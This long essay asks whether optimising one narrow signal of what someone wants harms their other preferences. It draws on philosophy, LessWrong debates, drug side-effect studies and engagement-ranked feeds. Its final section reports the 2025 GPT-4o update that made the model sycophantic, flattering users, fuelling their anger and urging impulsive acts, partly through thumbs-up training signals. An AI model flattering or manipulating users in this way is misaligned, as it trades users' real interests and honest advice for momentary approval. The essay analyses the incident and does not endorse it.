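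His readers debated Caplan's suggestion that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder simply have unusual preferences. Caplan's reason was that they would stop washing their hands if someone held a gun to their head. One reader answered that a man with a broken foot might also climb the stairs at gunpoint, and he would still be injured. Another defended Caplan by suggesting that such people want unusual certainty, for example that a door is locked. But a reader with the disorder described having to touch a red dish when leaving the house, out of a nagging fear that their mother would die, despite knowing that the dish made no difference. It is hard to see what that person would lose if the compulsion disappeared.

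Robin Hanson, another economist, objected that Alexander was biased against the unconscious mind and that a fair solution would be a compromise between it and the conscious mind. Alexander replied that one can't bargain with something that doesn't understand or keep agreements. He compared it to offering tornadoes a few empty villages to destroy if they would leave the rest alone. He still advised against suppressing every unconscious desire, just as foresters allow controlled burns to prevent larger fires.

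His reply is a good argument against negotiating with unconscious desires, but it doesn't show that they don't matter. A baby can't keep an agreement either, but its hunger still matters. Another reader argued that conscious principles are often guesses about reactions that come from elsewhere in the mind, so when a principle has repugnant implications, people usually revise it. Some desires are unwelcome only at certain times. A person may resent wanting to browse an entertaining website before a job interview but happily browse it afterwards.

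P. J. Eby, who had argued with Nesov about motivation, denied that there were two parties to reconcile. Another reader gave one reason to doubt the division: the mind has many processes, and the same process can be conscious at one moment and unconscious the next, as annoyance with a friend can be. If so, the woman's urge to stop may come partly from tiredness and partly from dread of the first sentence, rather than from a rival inside her, and she can ask separately whether she would mind losing each.

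Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, made the two-party picture precise in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a toy model from 2009. An unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, so it controls a conscious "slave" through pleasure and pain and by changing what the slave values. The slave might be obsessed with number theory because mathematics brings status, then suddenly decide, without ever learning why, that politics and philanthropy matter more. Such a person would sincerely say they loved mathematics for its own sake. They would also refuse wireheading without knowing the reason, that a wirehead has little chance of gaining status.

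Wei Dai considers three ways to extract this person's preferences and finds a difficulty in each. The first is to treat the person as one agent, so that the master's goals are the real ones and the love of mathematics is only a means, but the slave seems to be the one who is conscious. The second is to count only the slave's preferences, but these keep changing, so the answer depends on when they are extracted. The third is to seek a compromise, as Hanson does, but Wei Dai says he doesn't really understand the rationale for it.

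The options differ on how much a mathematician loses by giving up his friends to win a prize. If the master's goals count and the prize brings enough status, he has lost nothing important. If the slave's goals count, the loss may be serious this year but trivial next year, after the master has made the slave care about something else. A compromise requires deciding how much status makes up for the lost friendships, which the model doesn't specify.

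The model is invented, and Wei Dai says it ignores akrasia. One reader doubted that a master seeking status would choose mathematics, because too few people gain status from mathematics to explain the effort that goes into it. The reader also questioned Wei Dai's objection to changeable preferences, arguing that people fall in love partly by accident and don't love their partners any less when they realise this.

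### Could much of a full preference be dropped?

Even if the woman has many preferences, she might be glad to be rid of some of them. Wei Dai later started a debate on LessWrong about whether human values could be simple. One side pointed out that the mind is full of accidental complexity. For example, a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. This side argued that no one would insist on including these facts in an account of what such people value, and asked why we should assume that the rest of the complexity matters, especially to someone who would discard it on reflection.

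The reply was that the claim that people's values are simple is the one that needs evidence. People make decisions with complicated brains, and there is no reason to expect an accurate summary of what those brains value to have any particular rare property, such as being short. Another participant asked why simplicity should count as rare when so much of mathematics is simple. Neither side could measure how complex a person's values are, so they mostly argued about who had the burden of proof.

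If the first side is right about a particular person, the claim of harm is weaker. Suppose the woman reflects carefully and finds that she sees her friends out of habit. Losing those evenings would then do her little harm. But she would have to discover this by reflecting on friendship, and a search that scores only hours of writing will remove the evenings whether or not they matter. Keeping an attachment that turns out to be accidental would waste some of her time, but giving up one that mattered would be a worse mistake because she might be unable to get it back.

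She may also stop caring about it once it has gone, and then the loss will look like the removal of something accidental.

### Judging a mind that has changed

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would do this at once. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would erase these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These desires are easier to satisfy, so his life as a whole would contain more satisfaction. We can assume he would have been happy without the pill and doesn't want to take it.

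If more satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for a person, the pill is good for him even though he refuses it. John Rawls objected that this view treats people as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for a higher total. The alternative is to judge the pill by the preferences he already has, and by that standard it is bad for him.

In the woman's case, the two answers can be opposite. Suppose a drug makes her care ten times as much about writing as about rest or friends, so that a week is now worth 10 × ln(writing) + ln(rest) + ln(friends) to her. Her best possible week is then (10, 1, 1), but by her old preferences that week is worth 2.30, and no week that uses all 12 hours is worth less.

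We can't subtract the old loss from the new gain, because multiplying all her new values by 100 would make the gain look a hundred times larger without changing her new ranking. One could conclude that the two states of mind can't be compared at all. Arneson notes that we should then be neither glad nor sad for the sake of a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. On that view, the woman's drug neither harmed nor helped her, and nobody would have a reason to prevent it for her sake.

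A defender of the pill can say that people are often wrong about their own good because they neglect how they will feel later, like a smoker who ignores the regrets he will have at sixty. But if the smoker keeps smoking, he will have preferences that his choice frustrates. The man with the pill will come to love television only if he swallows it, so refusing it frustrates no love of television.

This suggests a rule that satisfying preferences matters but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them doesn't. Under that rule, the pill harms him and the drug harms the woman. The rule also blocks Zinke's preference adjustment machine, which makes people want whatever is already the case. But a man who reluctantly becomes a father may come to love his child more than anything he gave up, and under the rule that love can't make up for his losses. A weaker version would let new preferences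 outweigh old ones if the gain were large enough, but applying it would require the comparison that the numbers couldn't provide.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, considered the problem as it appears after a preference has changed. *The problem with suspiciously formed desires* (Pigliucci, 2013) reports a talk in which Elga discussed someone who finds their old friends dull and starts to seek out new ones. The person then realises, to their horror, that the change began when they started taking antidepressants. Most people would then distrust the new preference, and Elga asked whether they would be right to do so.

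He argued that there are only three good reasons to reconsider a preference, and that a suspicious source is not by itself one of them. First, new information may undermine a belief the preference depends on. If you learn that an assassin made you want the glass of water on your desk, the water is probably poisoned. Second, the preference may go against what you really prefer, as when an attractive picture on the cup leads a lover of caffeine to order decaf. Third, it may conflict with other preferences that matter more to you, as when you like flashy clothes but hate being embarrassed. Suspicious sources make people uneasy because they often come with one of these problems.

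Pigliucci adds that every preference has a cause. He may love symphonies but not atonal music because of what he heard as a child, and he doesn't think this obliges him to reconsider his taste. Antidepressants might also help someone see their friends more accurately, and the new view might last after they stop taking the drug.

Elga's test would detect a partial change. If the drug made the woman's friends seem dull to her while she still valued loyalty and missed her sister, the conflict would give her a reason to reconsider. But the test compares a preference with the others she holds now, so if the drug had changed those too, she would find no conflict and no false belief. Only his second reason could then count against the change, and only if her "real" preference could differ from the ones she has now, which the sceptics doubt.

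Her satisfaction with the ten-hour week after taking such a drug is therefore poor evidence that she did herself no harm, because she would report the same satisfaction whether the drug had freed her from a habit or destroyed something she loved.

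## What else changes when a person edits one motivation

The woman pictured a single Tuesday evening without the urge to stop writing, but she gets the same urge on many other evenings. Sometimes she dreads the next sentence, sometimes she is tired, and sometimes she doubts whether the report is worth writing. A drug that removed the urge would remove it on all these occasions, including the ones when she ought to stop. She could lose something even if she had unlimited time, because the same urge also helps her rest when she is tired and abandon work that isn't worth doing.

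### One urge on many occasions

Suppose she gets the urge 20 times in a few months: 12 times from dread, 5 from tiredness and 3 from doubt. When she stops because of dread, she loses an hour of useful writing. Stopping because she is tired saves her 2 hours of recovery the next day, and stopping because of doubt saves her 3 hours of work on pages she would later delete.

If the urge disappears, she gains 12 hours and loses 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19, so she ends up 7 hours worse off. If she could get rid of the dread alone, she would gain the 12 hours and lose nothing. If dread had caused 18 of the 20 urges, and tiredness and doubt one each, removing them all would have left her 13 hours ahead. Her wish is the same in each case, but whether losing the urge helps her depends on how often following it is the right choice, which she probably hasn't counted.

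Weakening the urge to stop writing may be safer than removing it, but only if the mistaken urges are the weak ones. Suppose a writer stops whenever her urge is above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Dread, which is a mistaken reason to stop, produces a 6, while doubt produces an 8 and tiredness a 9. A treatment that takes 2 points off every urge lets her write through dread but still stops her when she is doubtful or tired. If dread produces the 9 and tiredness the 6, the same treatment makes her write through tiredness and still stop out of dread.

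How far a change spreads depends on what the person changes. Leaving her phone in the kitchen removes one distraction from one room. Changing a belief affects everything she does because of that belief. One LessWrong reader had been putting off a task because they expected to make mistakes and thought the stakes were high. They felt more relaxed after deciding that mistakes were fine because someone would just ask them to make corrections. The new belief will probably help with other tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, but it would be dangerous for someone measuring out medicine. A drug can have even wider effects because it may act wherever the brain uses a particular chemical.

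*Dark Arts of Rationality*, a LessWrong post, suggests changing some of one's goals for practical reasons. It limits this to things people do for fun and feel no need to justify, not the values they would endorse on reflection. Its author mentions having mostly avoided the technique. The suggestion assumes that a person can change what motivates them without changing what they value. Nesov and Eby had debated roughly this assumption in April 2009.

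### Nesov and Eby on motivation and preference

Nesov distinguished preference, motivation and action. He used "preference" to mean a valuation of how he wants the world to be, which doesn't do anything by itself. Motivation is momentary and responds to what is currently possible. Preference usually influences motivation, and motivation drives action. A person uses willpower to act on a preference when their motivation conflicts with it, and in akrasia they habitually follow the motivation instead. Nesov thought working on motivation directly would be more efficient than using willpower. A person could motivate themselves to do something easy without coming to prefer it to something better.

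Eby agreed with most of this but denied that preference directly influences motivation. In his account, a preference is a feeling about an abstract goal and mostly reflects the person one would like to be, while a motivation is a feeling about a concrete goal. Someone may prefer excitement to boredom and therefore try rock climbing, but if they don't enjoy it, the preference won't make them want to go again. Eby concluded that people have to create, modify or delete their motivations independently of their preferences.

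His main evidence was that most people fail when they try to change their motivation by changing their preferences. Nesov answered that two things can be separate without being independent. This seems right, because people would also fail often if preferences had a weak influence on motivation.

Part of the disagreement was about what "preference" means. When Nesov asked whether Eby's "preference" was what Robin Hanson calls image, Eby drew no distinction that mattered to their discussion. Nesov meant something closer to a person's own interests, which can include other people's welfare. Nesov's "preference" resembles the woman's full preference, and Eby's resembles what she approves of.

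If Nesov is right, the woman can edit her motivation without changing how she ranks weeks. If the drug also weakened her wish to see her friends, she would still judge a week without them to be worse, and might return to them for that reason. But his view doesn't imply that the drug would change her motivation only on Tuesday evenings. He also accepted that outside influences, such as wireheading, can change preference itself.

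Editing one motivation could change others even if, as Eby thinks, the mind contains many separate motivations, each attached to a particular action or outcome. Having separate motivations seems to imply fewer side effects, since the woman could delete the one that takes her away from her desk and keep the ones that take her to dinner. But Eby also thinks the feelings behind motivations respond to fast, wordless predictions about what is going to happen, and his method is to find the prediction and change it, which makes such a selective edit less likely. If she predicts that readers will mock her report, the same prediction might make her stop writing, ask a colleague to check her figures, and refuse to send out careless work, so changing it would change all three.

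Eby also thinks that some preferences summarise a person's earlier motivations. After enough edits, the person might form new preferences that match her edited motivations and see nothing wrong with the result. And if preferences influence motivations as little as he says, they won't restore a motivation that she deleted by mistake.

He did recognise that an unwelcome motivation may be useful. He wrote that people who don't know what they get out of a behaviour can't readily decide that they no longer want it, so most of his work on procrastination involved finding out what a client was predicting.

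### Neuro-linguistic programming and its ecology check

Eby took his model from neuro-linguistic programming (NLP), a collection of self-help and therapy techniques that Richard Bandler and John Grinder developed in the 1970s. NLP describes thinking as a sequence of inner images, sounds and bodily sensations, which people can learn to notice and alter. Eby had studied it for about 20 years and claimed that nothing in mainstream psychology was nearly as useful. He cited its popularity among marketers and men who study how to seduce women, two groups that care about results. Other readers objected that a good experiment would be better evidence than any amount of popularity, and that most people offering evidence for NLP make money from it.

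Reviews of the research support the objectors. In *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming*, Witkowski (2010) found 33 studies in established journals that tested NLP's claims. Six supported them, 18 didn't, and 9 had unclear results. In *Neurolinguistic programming: a systematic review*, Sturt and colleagues (2012) found only ten usable studies of health outcomes, five of them randomised. They concluded that there was little evidence that NLP improves health, but attributed this to the small amount and poor quality of the research, not to strong evidence that NLP fails. Eby's distinction between preference and motivation could still be useful, since it doesn't depend on the techniques. One reader who was struggling with procrastination said it closely matched their experience.

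Eby's way of testing techniques also makes his successes weak evidence about side effects. If one technique doesn't change the motivation he is working on, he tries another a few minutes later, and continues until something works. He judges success by one behaviour. This test can show that a client has started cleaning their desk, but not whether the client has also become careless at work or colder to a friend. He also said that self-help techniques never worked for him until he learned to act as if they would, and that he neither knew nor cared whether his students' results were a placebo effect.

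NLP practitioners have a safeguard they call an ecology check. Before making a change, the client imagines living with it and asks what else it would affect, such as their health, family or work, and whether any part of them objects. The woman would ask when else she gets the urge to stop and what it has done for her then.

This is the right question, but she can only answer it with what comes to mind, which can leave out a lot, as the business students' lists of objectives show. She may also do the check when she is well rested and forget that tiredness is one of the reasons she stops.

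People who use such techniques sometimes report no side effects. One LessWrong reader recommended "preference integration", a way of reconciling competing preferences, and didn't think it had any unwanted effects. The reader had looked for side effects, since they listed drawbacks of their other methods, such as a slightly worse memory from writing everything down. But the technique may have had no side effects because it did nothing, or the reader may have failed to notice them. Research on Parkinson's disease gives some idea of how often people fail to notice or mention changes in themselves.

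### Dopamine drugs and new compulsions

Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors, to improve their movement. Neither doctor nor patient intends to change what the patient wants. But the experiments on rats and mice suggest that dopamine also contributes to wanting, and some patients on these drugs develop an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex.

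The largest early study was DOMINION, which Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010) published as *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. Researchers interviewed 3,090 patients, whom they selected at random from those attending specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. MDedge, a medical news site, reported these early figures from a conference:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
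|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

All four disorders were at least twice as common among patients taking an agonist. The four separate rates for these patients add up to 20.7%, but only 17% had any disorder, so some patients had more than one. If the disorders had occurred independently, about 19% of these patients would have had at least one. The difference is small, and an impulsive temperament could explain it, but we would also expect it if the drugs strengthened a motivation that all four behaviours share.

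DOMINION compared patients at a single point in time and did not randomly assign their drugs. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer also supported the study, although the result was unfavorable to manufacturers.

*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018), a French study, provides better evidence because it followed patients for up to five years. Of its 411 patients, 306 had no impulse control disorder at the start, and 94 of those (31%) later developed one. Many patients had not completed five years, and after adjusting for this the researchers estimated a five-year risk of 46%. The five-year risk was 51.5% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% for those who never had. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher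 than thought* reports that only 4 of the 94 new cases were in people who had never used agonists.

Few patients had avoided the drugs, so the true risk for that group could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Even so, three findings suggest that the drugs cause the disorders. The disorders were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment. Levodopa, which treats Parkinson's by a different route, had no strong association with them. The disorders also gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists.

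Other studies found the same pattern with lower rates. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took dopamine agonists and 6.9% of 217 who did not. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that in a Spanish study, 12.7% of 613 patients had a disorder, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* describes the ICARUS study, which found rates between 26.5% and 29.3% over two years.

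Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies, most of them of Parkinson's patients. Most estimates of how many patients had these behaviors fell between 15% and 35%, but they ranged from about 6% in East Asian groups to more than 50% elsewhere, partly because researchers used different definitions and methods. The behaviors don't seem to require Parkinson's disease. The review gives rates of 7% to 40% among people taking dopaminergic drugs for restless legs syndrome and 7% to 61% among those taking them for pituitary disorders. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) also reports more symptoms than usual. But researchers have studied these patients much less, and Wolfschlag and colleagues doubt that the results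 for Parkinson's apply to them.

A patient also can't tell in advance which desire will grow. Compulsive sexual behaviour and gambling are more common in men, and compulsive shopping and eating seem to be more common in women, but these are only tendencies. If the woman thought through her wish and decided a little extra interest in food would do her no harm, she might start gambling instead.

These effects are easy to miss. According to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, researchers first published the link in 2006, several years after doctors had begun prescribing the newer agonists. Few patients mention the problem unless someone asks. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues cite, relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves. In a Swedish study, 49% had told their doctors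 about their behaviour. Relatives may have a lower threshold for calling behaviour excessive, and patients may be ashamed to report a problem they know about. Asking the patient whether anything else has changed would miss many cases.

The damage can be serious. Families have had to take on gambling and shopping debts, and most relatives had received no warning. But some studies found mild symptoms and no clear effect on quality of life. A patient who can walk again may also think the drug is worth a modest increase in shopping. These studies show that a drug aimed at one problem can change several unrelated desires, but they don't show that most patients are worse off by their own standards.

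### Antidepressants and feeling less

People usually take an antidepressant to stop feeling so low. For many patients, other feelings fade too, which psychiatrists call emotional blunting. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* describes patients who feel a narrower range of emotions, and some who become indifferent to events and people that should matter to them. If this happened to the woman, she might see less of her friends and not mind.

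Blunting is common among people who take antidepressants. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* gives typical estimates of about 40% to over 60%. Read and colleagues found it in roughly 60% of 1,829 users, and a later international survey found it in 71% of 953. According to the review, such surveys may exaggerate the problem because people who have had a bad experience may be more willing to respond. In one study of 316 people with major depression, 35% stopped treatment because of blunting.

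Depression can also dull people's feelings, so some of the blunting may come from depression that the drug hasn't cured. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* discusses this possibility. It would help explain why, in *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder*, blunting eased over eight weeks in patients taking vortioxetine, which is itself an antidepressant. But the study had no comparison group, so the patients might have improved without the drug.

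Researchers can separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness by giving the drug to people who aren't depressed. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) did this in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*. For at least 21 days, 32 volunteers took 20 mg of escitalopram, a common antidepressant, and 34 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The review *SSRIs* reports that the drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity on two learning tasks.

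Reinforcement sensitivity is how strongly people's choices depend on the rewards they have learned to expect. In a standard model, someone choosing between options worth *a* and *b* picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *b*))), where *k* is their sensitivity. Suppose the options are worth 0.7 and 0.3. With a sensitivity of 5, a person picks the better one 88% of the time. If their sensitivity halves, they pick it 73% of the time, although they know just as well which is better. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

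*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* describes a study with an almost identical design and 64 healthy volunteers, some of whom may have taken part in both studies. Those taking escitalopram learned less from punishment. Someone who is less hurt by harsh comments on a draft might likewise learn from them more slowly.

This is evidence that the drug itself affects more than low mood, but performance on a laboratory task is very different from indifference to a friend. Depressed patients may also have little to lose. A man too depressed to leave the house may see his friends more often after treatment, even if he enjoys each visit less than he did before he was ill.

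### Welcome spillovers

An effect that spreads to other motivations can also be good for the person. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, acts like the appetite-reducing hormone GLP-1 and may also reduce the desire for alcohol. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot et al., 2025) tested this by giving low doses of the drug or a placebo to 48 people who weren't seeking treatment for their drinking. After about two months, those on semaglutide drank less than those on the placebo when offered alcohol in a laboratory. They also reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days. Among the few who smoked, the drug also seemed to reduce smoking.

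The trial was small and short, and a similar drug, exenatide, had done less well. In a 2022 trial with 127 patients, exenatide reduced heavy drinking no more than a placebo did, except perhaps among those with obesity. If such drugs do reduce drinking, then a drug taken for one purpose changes the desire for something else, as in the Parkinson's studies. Most people who wanted to eat less would be glad to drink less too, but someone who loved wine and never drank too much might not be.

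The effects of psychological treatment can also spread in a welcome way. In exposure therapy, a patient with a phobia gradually faces what they fear, the disaster they expect doesn't happen, and they usually become less afraid. Someone treated for a phobia of spiders may become able to enter the cellar without losing a sensible fear of traffic, because the treatment gives them evidence only about spiders.

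Treating one fear sometimes reduces others. Preusser, Margraf and Zlomuzica (2017) found that exposure to spiders also reduced people's fear of cockroaches. Kodzaga, Dere and Zlomuzica (2023) treated people who feared both spiders and heights, and found that exposure to spiders made them less afraid of heights too. Although a treatment that spreads this way might weaken useful fears, losing some fear was an improvement for these patients because they started out more afraid than the danger justified. The woman would benefit in the same way if her urge to stop was nearly always a mistake.

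Exposure also lets patients notice what is happening. They meet the spider, see what it does and can stop at any step, whereas someone taking a dopamine agonist may develop a new desire without connecting it to the drug.

### Narrow goals

The woman can also change her behaviour without altering any urge, by setting herself a goal. A goal directs her attention, and she may give less of it to other things. Staw and Boettger (1990) studied this in *Task Revision* by giving students a paragraph with errors in both grammar and content. Students told to work specifically on either the grammar or the content were less likely to correct both than students told simply to do their best.

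*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) cites this experiment and argues that goals cause systematic harm and that managers should treat them like prescription drugs, with a warning label. One of its examples is Sears, whose car repair staff responded to sales targets by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had done much of the research showing that specific, difficult goals improve performance, replied that the paper was bad scholarship based on anecdotes.

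Both sides could be right about their own evidence. An experiment that measures only performance on the target will show that goals work but won't detect what people neglect in order to reach them. A scandal like the one at Sears shows that serious neglect is possible, but is little evidence of how common it is. Staw and Boettger's experiment is more useful than either because it measured both what the students were aiming at and something they might overlook, though correcting a paragraph for a few minutes is much easier than organising a life.

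If the woman sets a goal of writing for four hours, she may forget to call her sister. But her affection for her sister hasn't changed, and she will probably feel guilty when she remembers.

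## Feeds and chatbots tuned to what people choose in the moment

The woman can try a few desks, one drug or a goal of four hours, while a social media company can search millions of posts for the ones most likely to keep her looking at her phone. Feeds and chatbots are therefore large tests of whether optimising one narrow signal of what a person wants damages the other things she wants. The signal may be whether she keeps scrolling or gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up. Researchers can find out what happened to her time, her relationships and her own opinion of what she saw.

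### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. They use a model to show how a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can make the host's mistake when it sees only their behaviour.

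Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Suppose the woman opens a video feed. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth *v* to her on average, and she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she wants more with probability *q* and has had enough with probability 1 − *q*. Once she has had enough, the videos are worth nothing to her, but after each one there is a probability *p* that her impulsive self goes straight on to the next before she can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

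On average, she watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos that she wants and then *p*/(1 − *p*) that she doesn't. This gives:

- videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective self can foresee all this, so she doesn't open the feed if the value would be negative. If *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, she wants five videos, and changing only the moreishness has these effects:

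| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, her sessions get longer until she suddenly gives up the feed altogether. The longest session she will accept is 15 videos, and a session that long is worth nothing to her.

The platform can't predict this from the length of her sessions. If better videos raised *q* to 0.9 and none of them hooked her, she would watch 10 and get a value of 20. If *q* stayed at 0.8 and *p* rose to about 0.83, she would also watch 10 but get a value of only 5. A company that records only viewing time would count the two changes as equally good.

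Videos that make her want to keep watching may also be better ones. Suppose each video is worth 3 + *p* to her. A little optimisation for engagement then helps her: as her sessions grow from 5 videos to 6.2, the value she gets rises from 10 to about 11.5. If the platform keeps optimising, her sessions reach almost 20 videos and the value she gets falls to 0.

Engagement can be a poor measure of how much a user benefits, even when she has no impulsive self. Ten videos worth 1.5 each leave her with a net value of 5, while five videos worth 3 each leave her with 10. She might watch all ten because the series takes that long to explain what she came to learn. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item.

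They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if each video has at most a 5% chance of hooking her, their average value stays within 0.1 of 3, and her best session is five videos long, she loses at most about 1.2 out of roughly 10.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. People who doubt that anyone has a settled full preference could dispute this. The model also assumes an optimistic degree of self-knowledge. The woman foresees every video she will waste time on, so she never expects to be worse off for opening the feed, however hard the platform optimises.

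### Limits that people set for themselves

An experiment on phone use gives reason to doubt this optimism. According to the Hamilton Project (2026), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, the 2020 experiment included about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered six major platforms. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports that the experiment tested temporary incentives to use social media less and a way for people to limit their own future screen time.

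People used their phones substantially less when they could set limits on their own use. Someone who already spends as long on her phone as she wants has no use for a limit. The reduction is stronger evidence of an inner conflict than a survey answer, because people acted on their wish to cut down. Temporary incentives also had lasting effects, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

Allcott and colleagues found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the video example, a woman opens the feed expecting to gain 6 but loses 1.5, because she thinks the chance of being hooked is 0.8 when it is 0.92. She can end up worse off than if the feed didn't exist, and she may keep going back.

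The researchers estimate that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. That is a large share, but people may be quite happy with the other two-thirds. The estimate also depends on an economic model of addiction. The raw finding is that people want one thing when they plan and do another later. Calling that difference a mistake assumes that the plan is a better guide to what they want than the later choice.

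### What Twitter users said they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the ranked feed with what people said they wanted to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users, who had not yet seen the feed, went through both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

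The recent tweets gave the researchers a baseline that reflected people's own choices. They couldn't have told from the ranked feed alone whether it showed angry tweets because of the ranking or because people followed angry accounts.

Overall, users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary), so engagement was a fair guide to what they said they wanted from the feed as a whole. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The ranked political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it, so the ranking raised engagement while showing users political tweets they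 rated lower.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would contain. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was happier than the ranked one, with less anger, sadness and anxiety. It also contained less partisanship and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed.

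Stated preferences had left something out too. The researchers asked "Do you want to see tweets like this?" about one tweet at a time, and someone can sincerely say no to each tweet from her opponents while also wanting to understand them. The researchers partly fixed the problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more from their own. They also had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

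People may also flatter themselves when they say what they want. A user who turns down celebrity gossip in a survey may enjoy it but not approve of it. This is a good reason not to treat survey answers as the truth about a person, but it doesn't make her clicks more reliable. The objection is also less convincing for the political tweets, because users said they didn't want more of these tweets and that the tweets made them angrier. Both answers are self-reports, but users seem to have little reason to pretend to be angry.

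The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit captured reactions to single tweets. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect may not last. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram rankings that found no significant effect on hostility to the other side over periods of two weeks to three months. That study couldn't detect whether rankings change what people write.

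### How approval got into a chatbot's training

A chatbot company can optimise for approval instead of attention. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

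OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. For this update, the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company kept its other goals but changed how much they counted, which can do damage even when a score includes everything that matters.

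The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier post, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

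This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed by itself. OpenAI also didn't measure how the flattery affected users.

### Flattery and quarrels

Suppose the woman misses dinner with her sister, they quarrel, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. She wants to feel better and to keep her relationship with her sister. A reply that takes her side may satisfy only the first preference.

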